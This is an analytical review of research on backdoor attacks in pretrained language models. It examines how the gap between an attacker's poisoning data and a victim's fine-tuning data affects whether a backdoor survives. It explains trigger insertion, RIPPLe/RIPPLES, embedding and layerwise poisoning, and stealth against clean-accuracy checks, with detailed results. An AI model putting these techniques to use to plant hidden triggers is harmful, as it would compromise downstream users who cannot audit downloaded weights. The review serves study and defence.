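# How a mismatch between poisoning data and fine-tuning data affects backdoor survival

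## Poisoned pretrained models and the attacker's guess about the task

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden rule that produces an output of an attacker's choosing whenever the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger, such as a word, a phrase or a pattern in an image. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model that other people will later adapt. Whether the backdoor survives depends partly on how closely the attacker's training data resembles the data used to adapt the model, which the attacker usually has to guess.

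Most people who build on language and image models start from a model someone else trained. A developer pretrains the model on a very large body of text or images, which takes more computing power than most users have. Users download the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on a smaller dataset for one task. Hugging Face (2026), a company that hosts models for download, counted more than 2 million public models and 13 million users in 2025. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, with more than 300,000 derivatives by Alibaba's count. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that users often have no means of auditing what they download.

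In weight poisoning, the attacker exploits that trust by planting a backdoor in a model's weights before releasing them. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) suggests that an attacker could get such weights into circulation by posing as a mirror site for a standard model or by offering a version specialised for some field. In the scenario of *Patronus* (2025), a paper on finding and removing backdoors of this type, the victim downloads the model from a public platform and fine-tunes it on private data. The victim's data are all clean, and the victim chooses them, the learning rate (the size of each training step) and everything else about the fine-tuning. After releasing the model, the attacker cannot act again until the finished system is running and they can give it an input containing the trigger.

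Suppose an attacker wants a film-review classifier to label bad reviews as positive, and picks as the trigger "cf", a string of letters that rarely appears in ordinary text. The attacker starts from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and takes a set of labelled reviews. The attacker inserts "cf" into half of them, labels those as positive whatever their content, and trains the model on the mixture. "Positive" is the target class, the class the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered inputs. A victim then downloads the model and fine-tunes it on SST-2, a public dataset of short film-review sentences with positive and negative labels. If the backdoor survives, adding "cf" to a negative review still makes the model classify it as positive. In one example from Kurita and colleagues, inserting "cf" into a sentence about a "lifeless movie" raised the model's confidence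 that the sentence was positive from 0.10% to 100%.

The word's rarity matters because a common word would set off the backdoor in unrelated text, where somebody would notice. Fine-tuning would also probably overwrite the meaning the attacker gave a common word.

Kurita and colleagues write the attacker's problem as a search for poisoned weights θ_P:

θ_P = arg min L_P(FT(θ))

Here L_P is the poisoning loss, which is low when the model assigns triggered inputs to the target class, and FT is the victim's fine-tuning. The attacker wants L_P to be low after fine-tuning, and also wants the fine-tuned model to perform its intended task as well as an unpoisoned one would. But FT depends on the victim's dataset, which the attacker may not have, so the attacker uses proxy data in its place.

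### Why clean fine-tuning can erase a backdoor

Fine-tuning on the victim's film reviews often weakens the rule that "cf" means positive, even though "cf" never appears in the reviews and so nothing in them contradicts the rule. The reason is a property of neural networks called catastrophic forgetting.

McCloskey and Cohen gave the classic demonstration of catastrophic forgetting in 1989, using arithmetic. As French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, they taught a small network 17 sums involving the number one until it got them all right, then taught it 17 sums involving two. Within one to five rounds of practice on the twos, its accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round it was zero. The network stored both sets of sums in the same weights, so adjusting the weights for one set disturbed the other,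 even though the sums did not contradict each other.

A backdoor shares weights with the victim's task. Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, explain how this affects a rare trigger word such as "cf". The model's embedding for "cf" may stay as the attacker left it, since no clean review contains the word. But training on ordinary reviews changes the weights in the model's deeper layers, which the backdoor needs to turn "cf" into a "positive" prediction.

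Even when the attacker guesses the victim's data exactly, a backdoor can lose much of its effectiveness in fine-tuning or none of it. Cui and colleagues tested plain data poisoning, the basic attack, which trains on triggered and relabelled examples and makes no provision for later fine-tuning. They poisoned a language model with SST-2 reviews and then fine-tuned it on clean SST-2 reviews, and the trigger's success rate fell from 100% to 70%. Li and colleagues also used the same dataset for both steps, but they fine-tuned at five times the learning rate they had used for poisoning, and the success rate of plain data poisoning was 12.0%. Kurita and colleagues saw no loss under gentler fine-tuning. A low success rate with proxy data is therefore little evidence of a poor guess unless we know what rate the victim's own data would have given under the same settings.

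A model that forgets a behaviour in this sense can still retain the information behind it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on an artificial grammar and fine-tuned them on sequences that left out some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing sequences with the missing rules, but their internal representations of those rules stayed almost intact and began to decay only after orders of magnitude more training. A model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one showed a similar pattern. None of these experiments involved a backdoor, so they apply to triggers only by analogy, but they suggest that a trigger may leave traces in the model after it stops working.

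### How far the attacker's data can be from the victim's

The attacker's guess can be slightly or very wrong. The table shows five cases, using the review classifier as the example.

| Gap | Attacker poisons with | Victim fine-tunes on |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | SST-2 film reviews, positive or negative | SST-2 film reviews, positive or negative |
| Same task and classes, another domain | Product reviews, positive or negative | Film reviews, positive or negative |
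| Same classes, very different inputs | Social-media posts of a few words, positive or negative | Film reviews of several hundred words, positive or negative |
| Different label space | Film reviews, positive or negative | Film reviews, one star to five |
| Different kind of task | Film reviews, positive or negative | Mathematics problems with written solutions |

Kurita and colleagues call the same-dataset case "full data knowledge". It is plausible because many people fine-tune on public benchmarks or on text that anyone can scrape from the web, though an attacker is unlikely to get hold of medical records or other personal data. It also gives a rough ceiling for what an attack can achieve.

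Their other setting is "domain shift", in which the attacker has data for a similar task from a different domain. They use the term only for the second row of the table. An attacker who poisons with Yelp or Amazon reviews still knows that the victim will sort text into positive and negative, and is wrong only about the subject matter. An attack that works under domain shift therefore does not necessarily work whatever the victim does.

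Another domain and very different inputs differ only by degree, and nobody has defined a precise boundary between them. Images provide the clearest examples of very different inputs. Handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers share ten classes but look quite different. A different label space (the set of classes that a classifier can choose between) creates a different kind of difficulty, because the target class may no longer exist. The victim also normally has to attach a new task head, the final layer that turns the model's internal representation into classes. If the new task is solving mathematics problems, there may be no classes at all.

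Usage has changed since then. *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) kept the two settings and added a third, in which the attacker has no data for the task and uses general text such as Wikipedia articles instead. It also classed one odd pair of datasets as domain shift. One is for detecting whether two questions mean the same thing, and the other is for detecting whether a passage contains the answer to a question. Both have two classes, but the classes mean different things, so the gap is wider than the one between film reviews and product reviews.

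For image models, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, use "domain shift" for any two datasets from the same family of tasks in which the target class keeps its meaning. One pair is two collections of aerial images that both include the class "parking lot". This definition covers the second and third rows of the table, and they make no claim about unrelated tasks. They use "in-domain" when the attacker's examples come from the same source as the victim's but do not overlap with them, which is slightly harder for the attacker than full data knowledge.

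### How to tell whether the backdoor survived

The usual test of a text backdoor takes inputs from outside the target class, inserts the trigger and counts how many the fine-tuned model now puts in the target class. This is the label flip rate:

label flip rate = triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class ÷ all triggered inputs from other classes

If 1,000 negative reviews contain "cf" and the model marks 950 of them as positive, the label flip rate is 95%.

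Low rates need more care, because every classifier makes mistakes. Li and colleagues tested plain data poisoning on SST-2, with "negative" as the target class. The poisoned model put 12% of triggered reviews in the target class, but an unpoisoned model put 8.9% of the same triggered reviews there through ordinary error. Even the 3.1-point difference may overstate the backdoor's effect. The poisoned model was also somewhat less accurate on reviews without a trigger, at 90.4% against 92.5%, so some of the extra flips could be ordinary mistakes.

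*Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proposed reporting the difference between the rates at which poisoned and clean models put triggered text in the target class. Subtracting the clean model's rate changes little for a rare-word trigger in a model that has had no further fine-tuning, where the rates were 100% for the poisoned model and 8.92% for the clean one. It changes a lot when the trigger is a rewrite of the whole sentence. Clean BERT models put 79% to 85% of SST-2 reviews in the target class after the reviews were rewritten in the style of poetry, the Bible, Shakespeare or song lyrics, partly because the rewriting made some sentences strange and changed the meaning of others.

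The clean model also has to go through the same fine-tuning as the poisoned one. On a test of toxic comments, Kurita and colleagues found that an unpoisoned model "flipped" 7.3% of triggered comments under one set of settings and 13.9% under another with a higher learning rate and smaller batches.

Many papers instead report an attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that give the attacker's output, but they calculate it in different ways. Yang and colleagues leave out inputs that already belonged to the target class, so their figure is really a label flip rate. The conventional version in Jin and colleagues includes those inputs, which can produce a high rate even when the backdoor no longer works. For example, if 500 of 1,000 tissue images are healthy and the target class is "no tumour", a perfectly accurate model that ignores the trigger has an attack success rate of 50%, because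 it correctly puts the 500 healthy images in that class. Jin and colleagues found a similar effect when they ran one older attack on images from a hospital outside the victim's training data. The attack success rate was 57.0%, but their stricter flip rate was only 1.9%. The stricter rate counts an image only if it belongs to another class and the model had kept it out of the target class until the trigger was added.

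Neither measure is very informative without clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on inputs that contain no trigger. A spam filter that labels every email "not spam" has a label flip rate of 100%, since every spam message with the trigger gets through. But spam without the trigger gets through too, so the filter is useless and the trigger isn't the cause.

After plain data poisoning and fine-tuning on a public collection of emails, Kurita and colleagues' spam filter let through 97.1% of triggered spam. On clean email it scored only 41.0, compared with 99.0 for an unpoisoned filter. These scores are macro F1, which averages a score for each class that accounts for both false alarms and misses. If seven in ten emails were legitimate, a filter that always answered "not spam" would also score about 41, the average of 0 for spam and about 82 for legitimate email. The 97.1% is therefore poor evidence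 of a working backdoor, since such a filter would let through all spam, with or without a trigger.

Clean accuracy is also the only figure the victim can check. The victim cannot compute a flip rate without knowing the trigger, but will normally test the model on held-out clean data, and a filter that lets everything through would fail that test.

A bad guess about the task can ruin a model's accuracy on clean inputs even when the attack success rate is perfect. Yang and colleagues took a model that could already tell whether a passage answers a question and poisoned it with the question-matching data. The attack success rate was 100%, but accuracy on clean inputs fell from 91.6% to 48.2%, about chance for a two-way choice. They did not fine-tune the model after poisoning it in that test. A victim who fine-tuned it on the original task might well have restored the accuracy, and might also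 have removed the backdoor.

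## Sentiment, toxicity and spam: the first test of proxy data

Yang and colleagues used question-matching data as a proxy for a very different task. In 2020, Kurita and colleagues had tried milder mismatches, such as product reviews in place of film reviews and one email collection in place of another. They also gave the attacker a way to prepare for fine-tuning on unseen data. This method relies on the proxy data to represent the victim's data.

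The attacker wants weights that will have a low poisoning loss after the victim fine-tunes them. In principle, the attacker could pick some weights, run the victim's whole fine-tuning, measure how well the backdoor survived, adjust the weights and repeat. That puts one optimisation inside another, which ordinary gradient descent cannot solve directly. Kurita and colleagues instead looked at how the victim's first training step affects the backdoor.

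### What one step of fine-tuning does

A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, giving the rate at which a loss rises as that weight increases. Training lowers a loss by moving the weights a small distance against its gradient. Write θ_P for the poisoned weights, η for the learning rate and ∇L_FT for the gradient of the victim's loss. The first step of fine-tuning then takes the weights from θ_P to

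θ_P − η∇L_FT(θ_P)

The poisoning loss L_P has its own gradient at the same point. For any small move d in the weights,

L_P(θ_P + d) ≈ L_P(θ_P) + ∇L_P(θ_P) · d

The dot is an inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Putting the victim's step in place of d gives the change in the poisoning loss:

L_P(θ_P − η∇L_FT(θ_P)) − L_P(θ_P) = −η ∇L_P(θ_P) · ∇L_FT(θ_P) + O(η²)

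The last term stands for everything that shrinks with the square of the learning rate, which matters little if the step is small.

If the inner product is positive, the victim's step lowers the poisoning loss and strengthens the backdoor, even though the victim has never seen the trigger. If it is negative, the step raises the poisoning loss and weakens the backdoor. This is how training on clean film reviews can weaken the rule about "cf". *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) applies the same formula to language models that are learning new facts. The more negative the similarity between the gradient of a mastered example and the gradient of the new material, the more prone the model is to forget that example.

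Kurita and colleagues turned the formula into a training method, Restricted Inner Product Poison Learning, or RIPPLe. Instead of minimising the poisoning loss alone, the attacker minimises

L_P(θ) + λ max(0, −∇L_P(θ) · ∇L_FT(θ))

The second term is a penalty that is zero when the inner product is zero or positive and grows as the inner product becomes more negative. λ sets how much the penalty counts. Training with this penalty steers the attacker towards weights where the backdoor works and the victim's first step will not undo it.

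But the penalty contains the gradient of the victim's loss, which an attacker can't compute without the victim's data. Kurita and colleagues use the gradient of a loss on proxy data instead and leave the rest of the method unchanged. This substitution is safe if, whenever the proxy gradient has a non-negative inner product with the poisoning gradient, the victim's gradient does too.

### When the proxy gives the wrong sign

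Take a model with only two weights and a learning rate of 0.1. At the attacker's current weights, the poisoning gradient is (1, 0.5).

| Data | Gradient | Inner product with (1, 0.5) | Change in poisoning loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | (1, 0) | 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 | −0.1 × 1 = −0.1 |
| Victim's | (−1, 1) | 1 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5 | −0.1 × (−0.5) = +0.05 |

Based on the proxy data, the attacker expects fine-tuning to lower the poisoning loss by 0.1, but the victim's step raises it by 0.05. RIPPLe's penalty is zero on the proxy data, so it does nothing to change these weights. On the victim's data, the penalty would have been 0.5λ, and training would have moved the weights to reduce it.

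In this example the proxy and victim gradients point in largely opposite directions, but a better proxy can also mislead the attacker. If the victim's gradient were (0.3, −1), its inner product with the proxy gradient would be positive, but the poisoning loss would still rise by 0.02. This is because the second weight matters to both the backdoor and the victim's task, and the proxy gradient contains no information about it. The possible error in the attacker's forecast depends on the distance between the two gradients.

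The attacker may also make the opposite mistake and weaken the backdoor unnecessarily if the proxy gradient conflicts with it but the victim's gradient does not.

Even with the right data, the formula covers only one small step. SST-2 has about 68,000 labelled training sentences, by Yang and colleagues' count. A victim who goes through them three times in batches of 32, as in Kurita and colleagues' experiments, takes more than 6,000 steps, and both gradients change along the way. Those victims also mostly used Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight, so their steps did not exactly follow the gradient in the formula.

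*Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) examines a related formula for how much the final weights depend on the order in which a model learns two tasks. With one step on each task and a learning rate of at most 0.01, the measured difference was 99% to 100% of the predicted one. The author considers it an empirical question whether such a quantity is informative about training for hundreds of steps.

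A positive inner product also does not guarantee that a backdoor will survive intact. Cui and colleagues later chose triggers to increase the cosine similarity between the poisoned and clean gradients, which is the inner product divided by the lengths of both and runs from −1 to 1. In their test, plain data poisoning had a similarity of 0.20 and its success rate fell to 70%, while a trigger with a similarity of 0.60 kept its 100% success rate. They measured these gradients at the model's final layer rather than over all its weights, so their numbers cannot be applied directly to RIPPLe's penalty. Their results suggest that removing conflict between the gradients may protect a backdoor less than making them agree.

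### A head start for the trigger word

Kurita and colleagues added a second technique to RIPPLe and called the combination RIPPLES. Before poisoning begins, the attacker gives the trigger word an embedding that the model already associates with the target class, so that "cf" starts out with a meaning similar to that of a word of praise. This association should survive clean fine-tuning, which hardly changes a rare word's embedding.

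The proxy data matter here too, because the attacker uses them to find words associated with the target class. For positive reviews, these words are much the same across datasets. Kurita and colleagues list "great", "excellent" and "amazing" for all three of their review proxies, although "delicious" comes first for Yelp. They gave extra weight to frequent words, guessing that these are less tied to one subject.

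The lists for legitimate email share no entries. The list from Lingspam, the proxy data, includes "language", "linguistics", "of" and several punctuation marks. The list from Enron, the victim's data, includes "vince", "louise", "attached" and the two halves of the name "Enron".

### The set-up

All the main experiments used BERT. For each task, Kurita and colleagues poisoned it once with the victim's own dataset and once with each proxy, then fine-tuned each poisoned model on the victim's clean data.

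| Task | Victim's data | Proxy data | Target class | Average length of victim's texts | Trigger words per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | SST-2 | IMDb, Yelp, Amazon | Positive | 11 words | 1 |
| Toxicity | OffensEval | Jigsaw, Twitter | Not toxic | 32 words | 3 |
| Spam | Enron | Lingspam | Not spam | 328 words | 30 |

IMDb contains full-length film reviews, Yelp contains reviews of businesses, and Amazon contains reviews of products. The toxicity datasets contain online comments and posts labeled for offensive or abusive language. The number of trigger words rises with the length of the texts, so triggers make up about one word in eleven in all three tasks.

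Every proxy has the same task and the same two classes as the victim's data, so these experiments cannot show what happens when the victim's classes differ from the attacker's.

Kurita and colleagues chose the attacker's settings on a poisoned version of IMDb. They tried different values of λ and different numbers of training steps, kept the best settings that lowered clean performance by no more than two points, and used them in nearly all their experiments. As a result, the methods differ in more than the penalty. The paper lists 1,250 steps for plain data poisoning and 5,000 for RIPPLe and RIPPLES, although its text mentions 5,000 for plain poisoning as well. If the list is right, longer training could explain some of RIPPLe's advantage.

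### Sentiment: the other film reviews were the worst proxy

Each cell in the table below shows the label flip rate followed by clean accuracy, both in percent. An unpoisoned model scored 4.2 / 92.9.

| Attacker's data | Plain data poisoning | RIPPLe | RIPPLES |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (the victim's own) | 100 / 91.5 | 100 / 93.1 | 100 / 92.3 |
| IMDb | 14.5 / 83.1 | 99.8 / 92.7 | 100 / 92.2 |
| Yelp | 100 / 90.8 | 100 / 92.4 | 100 / 92.3 |
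| Amazon | 100 / 91.4 | 100 / 92.2 | 100 / 92.4 |

Plain data poisoning lost none of its effectiveness with Yelp or Amazon but nearly all of it with IMDb. The subject matter would suggest the opposite, since IMDb and SST-2 both consist of film reviews and the other two datasets do not. Text length may explain the result. Yang and colleagues give average lengths of about 230 words for IMDb, 79 for Amazon and 10 for the SST-2 training sentences. Later experiments that swapped IMDb and SST-2 are relevant to this explanation.

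The 14.5% may not reflect a backdoor. That model got 16.9% of clean reviews wrong. If its mistakes fell evenly on positive and negative reviews, it would have called about 17% of negative reviews positive without any trigger. So plain poisoning with IMDb seems to have lost the backdoor and reduced accuracy on clean reviews. RIPPLe recovered both with the same proxy, which is the paper's best evidence that a gradient from another dataset can be good enough.

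Which proxy fails depends partly on the model. When Kurita and colleagues repeated the sentiment experiment with XLNet, another language model, plain poisoning flipped 94.9% of triggered reviews with either IMDb or Amazon as the proxy, but only 50.5% with Yelp. RIPPLe raised the Yelp figure to 97.2%. We therefore can't rank the three datasets by distance from SST-2 using the BERT results alone.

### Toxicity: a partial loss that the victim would not notice

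For toxicity the second number in each cell is the macro F1 score on clean data. An unpoisoned model scored 7.3 / 80.2.

| Attacker's data | Plain data poisoning | RIPPLe | RIPPLES |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (the victim's own) | 99.2 / 78.3 | 100 / 79.3 | 100 / 79.3 |
| Jigsaw | 74.2 / 81.2 | 80.4 / 79.4 | 96.7 / 80.7 |
| Twitter | 79.5 / 77.3 | 87.1 / 79.7 | 100 / 80.9 |

Here both proxies weakened plain poisoning by 20 to 25 points, but neither eliminated its effect. Most attackers would still be satisfied with a filter that lets through three-quarters of triggered toxic comments. Testing on clean data wouldn't warn the victim either, because the model poisoned with Jigsaw scored slightly higher than the unpoisoned one.

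The penalty helped less than it had for sentiment. RIPPLe beat plain poisoning by 6 points with Jigsaw and 8 with Twitter. The trigger word's head start added another 16 and 13 points, respectively. One plausible reason is that the penalty depends on the proxy gradient matching the victim's across the whole model, while the head start depends mainly on a few words meaning the same thing in both datasets. For instance, "thank" is among the words most typical of inoffensive text in OffensEval, Jigsaw and Twitter. Kurita and colleagues did not test this explanation.

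### Spam: the mismatch damages the filter

The spam results use the same two measures, and an unpoisoned filter scored 0.4 / 99.0.

| Attacker's data | Plain data poisoning | RIPPLe | RIPPLES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron (the victim's own) | 97.1 / 41.0 | 0.4 / 98.8 | 57.8 / 98.8 |
| Lingspam | 97.3 / 41.0 | 24.5 / 68.1 | 60.5 / 68.8 |

The published ACL conference paper and the preprint agree on every figure in this table, including the repeated 41.0, which looks like a misprint. Plain data poisoning ruined the filter even with the victim's own emails, so there was no useful backdoor for a mismatch to weaken.

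RIPPLe with the victim's own data failed in the opposite way, producing a working filter but no effective backdoor. The filter let through 0.4% of triggered spam, the same share as an unpoisoned filter. Only RIPPLES produced both a working filter and a backdoor, and the backdoor succeeded a little more than half the time.

When Lingspam replaced the real data as a proxy, the flip rate for RIPPLES barely changed, from 57.8% to 60.5%, but the clean score fell from 98.8 to 68.8. A victim who tested the spam filter would probably reject it because of that drop.

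The trigger may not have caused the 60.5%. If seven in ten emails are legitimate and all the filter's mistakes are missed spam, a score of 68.8 would mean that the filter lets through about two-thirds of ordinary spam. In that case, the trigger would have had no effect.

The RIPPLe result suggests otherwise. That filter had almost the same clean score, 68.1, but let through only 24.5% of spam with the trigger. Unless the trigger made spam easier to catch, most of the filter's mistakes must have been legitimate emails marked as spam. If the RIPPLES filter made the same kind of mistake, the trigger does explain much of the 60.5%. The flip rate for spam without the trigger would show whether it does, but the paper doesn't report one.

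These false alarms could arise because the "not spam" classes of the two datasets contain quite different emails. According to *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, Lingspam contains 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate messages from a mailing list for linguists. *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes* reports that Enron's legitimate emails came from particular users at the company. A model that has learned to recognise legitimate mail by its discussion of linguistics could easily classify an energy trader's emails as spam.

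That cannot be the whole explanation, because the victim then trains the filter on Enron emails, which should correct the mistake. In a later run from Lingspam to Enron, with one trigger per email and a higher learning rate, Li and colleagues found clean scores of about 98.7 and flip rates of about 2% for both plain poisoning and RIPPLe. The same pair of datasets can therefore produce a filter with poor clean scores, or one with good clean scores and almost no backdoor.

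The spam experiment also gave the attacker some help from the victim's data. The value of λ that Kurita and colleagues had chosen on IMDb prevented the model from learning the backdoor, so they used held-out Enron emails to choose one ten thousand times smaller. They used the new value for the Lingspam runs too, although an attacker with only Lingspam could not have chosen it this way.

### Why spam was harder

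Kurita and colleagues conjecture that spam resists the attack because its signals are so strong. An email that repeatedly mentions drugs and get-rich-quick schemes is obviously spam, and a few nonsense words have to outweigh all of that evidence. They did not test this idea, and other explanations are possible. Enron emails are about thirty times as long as SST-2 sentences, and length might matter even when the proportion of trigger words is the same.

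Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) provide a partial check in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*. They used RIPPLES to poison models with SST-2, fine-tuned them on various datasets, and counted how many trigger insertions it took to change a model's answer. The sampled IMDb and Enron texts were similar in length, averaging 299 and 327, but IMDb reviews needed 4.0 insertions on average and Enron emails needed 9.3. Length alone therefore does not explain the difficulty of spam.

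However, that comparison also changes the task. A model poisoned with film reviews still faces a sentiment task on IMDb but has to learn a new task on Enron, and that alone could explain the difference. Shen and colleagues also tested their own attack, which ties the trigger to a fixed internal representation instead of a class, so it doesn't favour sentiment over spam in the same way. It needed 1.5 insertions on IMDb and 5.0 on Enron. Spam therefore does seem harder to attack, for a reason other than length or a change of task.

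Kurita and colleagues' explanation remains unconfirmed, because the strong signals could equally be in the legitimate mail. If a filter learns that real Enron emails mention certain colleagues and attachments, it will flag a spam message that lacks those words, even with "cf" inserted thirty times. To separate the two explanations, someone could remove the most predictive words from the spam, then from the legitimate mail, and see which change makes the trigger more effective.

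### Harsher fine-tuning

Almost every figure in the sentiment table is at or near 100%, which makes it a weak test of proxies. Two backdoors of very different strength can both flip the classification of every review if fine-tuning is gentle. Kurita and colleagues therefore repeated the sentiment and toxicity experiments with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 8 texts instead of 32. They reported no spam results at higher learning rates because training on the clean emails broke down.

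The next table shows label flip rates for sentiment under these harsher settings. The rate for an unpoisoned model was 6.3%. "Head start alone" means the attacker changed the trigger's embedding but did no poisoning.

| Attacker's data | Plain data poisoning | RIPPLe | Head start alone | Plain poisoning with head start | RIPPLES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (the victim's own) | 39.5 | 50.5 | 38.6 | 50.7 | 63.1 |
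| IMDb | 10.3 | 29.6 | 30.1 | 29.0 | 52.8 |
| Yelp | 25.5 | 14.3 | 32.0 | 37.6 | 50.0 |
| Amazon | 14.7 | 10.3 | 32.7 | 57.2 | 55.8 |

Under gentle fine-tuning, RIPPLe had appeared to work equally well with all four datasets. Under harsher fine-tuning, it flips 50.5% of triggered reviews with the victim's own data and between 10.3% and 29.6% with a proxy. With Amazon as the proxy, the rate is only four percentage points above that of an unpoisoned model. The backdoors built with proxy gradients were much less robust than the one built with the victim's data.

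The penalty showed no benefit with Yelp and Amazon as proxies. RIPPLe did worse than plain poisoning with both, which could be because the penalty was reducing conflicts that the victim's data did not cause. But some of the gap may come from ordinary mistakes by the plain-poisoned models, which were less accurate on clean reviews (87.0% and 82.3%, against 91.3% and 90.4% for RIPPLe).

IMDb was the worst proxy for plain poisoning under the default settings, but it is now the best for RIPPLe. Kurita and colleagues had chosen λ and the number of steps on IMDb, so the method may suit that dataset better. An attacker who tuned on Amazon might have seen a different ranking of the proxies.

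The head start holds up better across datasets. Alone, it gives 38.6% with the victim's data and 30% to 33% with the proxies. Adding the penalty helps a great deal with IMDb, somewhat with Yelp and not at all with Amazon, where plain poisoning with a head start does slightly better than RIPPLES.

Most of the harm to the backdoor came from the higher learning rate. When Kurita and colleagues tested RIPPLES with the victim's own data and changed one setting at a time, smaller batches left the flip rate at 99.7%, while the higher learning rate cut it to 65.0%. The one-step formula partly explains this drop. Raising the learning rate 2.5 times multiplies the terms the formula leaves out by 6.25, so the penalty controls a smaller part of each step's effect.

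A difference between the attacker's and the victim's learning rates does not seem to be the cause. Poisoning at the victim's higher rate gave 60.2% with the victim's data, slightly below the 63.1% at the lower rate. With IMDb it gave 100%, but clean accuracy was 50.9%, so the model no longer distinguished good reviews from bad.

The toxicity experiment came out differently. Under the harsher settings an unpoisoned model "flipped" 13.9% of triggered comments, and the poisoned models had these flip rates:

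| Attacker's data | Plain data poisoning | RIPPLe | RIPPLES |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (the victim's own) | 56.7 | 64.2 | 100 |
| Jigsaw | 57.1 | 65.0 | 81.7 |
| Twitter | 49.6 | 66.7 | 91.3 |

For RIPPLES, harsher fine-tuning again widened the gap between backdoors built with the victim's data and those built with proxy data. For RIPPLe, it removed the gap. For plain poisoning, it left no gap with Jigsaw and a seven-point gap with Twitter. Most of the advantage of knowing the victim's data disappeared because the backdoor built with those data lost more than 40 points, while the one built with Jigsaw lost 17.

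## Swapping the datasets: why direction and text length matter

Kurita and colleagues fine-tuned every sentiment model on SST-2, so they did not test whether SST-2 would make a good proxy for longer reviews. In 2021, two studies tested a pair of film-review datasets in both directions, poisoning with IMDb and fine-tuning on SST-2, then swapping the two.

Swapping the poisoning and fine-tuning datasets is a useful test because it doesn't change how similar they are. If a backdoor survives in one direction but not the other, similarity alone can't explain the difference.

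IMDb and SST-2 differ most obviously in length. IMDb reviews average about 230 words, while SST-2 training sentences average 10 and test sentences average 20 by Yang and colleagues' count.

### Gentle fine-tuning, one trigger per hundred words

Yang and colleagues compared plain data poisoning, RIPPLES and their own method, embedding poisoning. Embedding poisoning changes only the trigger word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. The attacker adjusts those numbers until the model assigns texts containing the trigger to the target class.

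They started from BERT models already trained to classify clean texts. For plain data poisoning, they trained the model for three more passes over the attacker's data, with the trigger in half of the texts outside the target class. They kept the version with the highest attack success rate among those that lost at most one point of clean accuracy. The victim then fine-tuned for three passes and kept the version that did best on clean validation data. At one trigger word per 100 words, a typical SST-2 sentence received one trigger and a typical IMDb review about two.

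Each cell below shows the attack success rate followed by clean accuracy, both in percent. Unpoisoned models scored 7.2 / 92.7 on SST-2 and 8.7 / 93.4 on IMDb.

| Attacker's data → victim's data | Plain data poisoning | RIPPLES | Embedding poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → SST-2 | 100 / 92.4 | 100 / 92.5 | 100 / 92.4 |
| IMDb → SST-2 | 94.2 / 92.7 | 99.5 / 92.2 | 100 / 93.2 |
| IMDb → IMDb | 98.6 / 93.8 | 98.1 / 88.7 | 98.8 / 93.5 |
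| SST-2 → IMDb | 34.6 / 93.8 | 98.2 / 88.6 | 98.3 / 93.7 |

When plain data poisoning used the wrong film review dataset, its success rate fell by 6 points if the victim fine-tuned on SST-2 and by 64 points, to 34.6%, if the victim fine-tuned on IMDb. Ordinary mistakes can't account for all of that 34.6%, because the model was slightly more accurate on clean reviews than the unpoisoned one. The trigger still flipped about a quarter of the reviews outside the target class, and the victim would have had no warning.

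The other two attacks hardly depended on direction. RIPPLES lowered clean accuracy on IMDb by about five points, but the drop was the same with the victim's own data, so the mismatch wasn't responsible.

Embedding poisoning probably survives because clean fine-tuning hardly changes a rare word's embedding, which is also why the trigger keeps its head start in RIPPLES. Fine-tuning also probably changes little about how the rest of the model recognises praise or criticism, since the victim's task depends on that too. This would protect the backdoor only if the victim's task is also sentiment analysis.

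### Harsher fine-tuning, one trigger per text

Li and colleagues ran the same swap under conditions much worse for the attacker. They poisoned at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for five passes, and the victim fine-tuned at 10⁻⁴ for three. They kept the last version of each model instead of choosing the best. They put one trigger in every text, whether it had ten words or several hundred, and used "negative" as the target class.

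Their own attack, layerwise poisoning, tries to put the backdoor where fine-tuning will disturb it least. BERT processes a text through 12 layers in turn, and fine-tuning mostly changes the later ones. Ordinary poisoning measures its loss only at the last layer, so most of the backdoor ends up in the later layers too. Layerwise poisoning attaches the same small classifier to the output of every layer and adds up the losses:

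L = Σᵢ [ L_P(i) + L_C(i) ]

L_P(i) is low when the output of layer i puts triggered texts in the target class, and L_C(i) is low when it classifies clean texts correctly. Even the first layers therefore have to respond to the trigger. Li and colleagues poisoned a model with SST-2 and then fine-tuned it on SST-2. Its early layers still responded to the trigger, and the effect faded only in the top few layers.

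The next table gives label flip rates. Unpoisoned models had rates of 8.9% on SST-2 and 8.6% on IMDb. For the RIPPLe column, Li and colleagues used the gradient penalty but did not give the trigger word a specially chosen starting embedding.

| Attacker's data → victim's data | Plain data poisoning | RIPPLe | Layerwise poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → SST-2 | 12.0 | 18.0 | 56.5 |
| IMDb → SST-2 | 14.4 | 16.0 | 51.0 |
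| IMDb → IMDb | 17.7 | 24.5 | 44.0 |
| SST-2 → IMDb | 11.0 | 11.5 | 15.0 |

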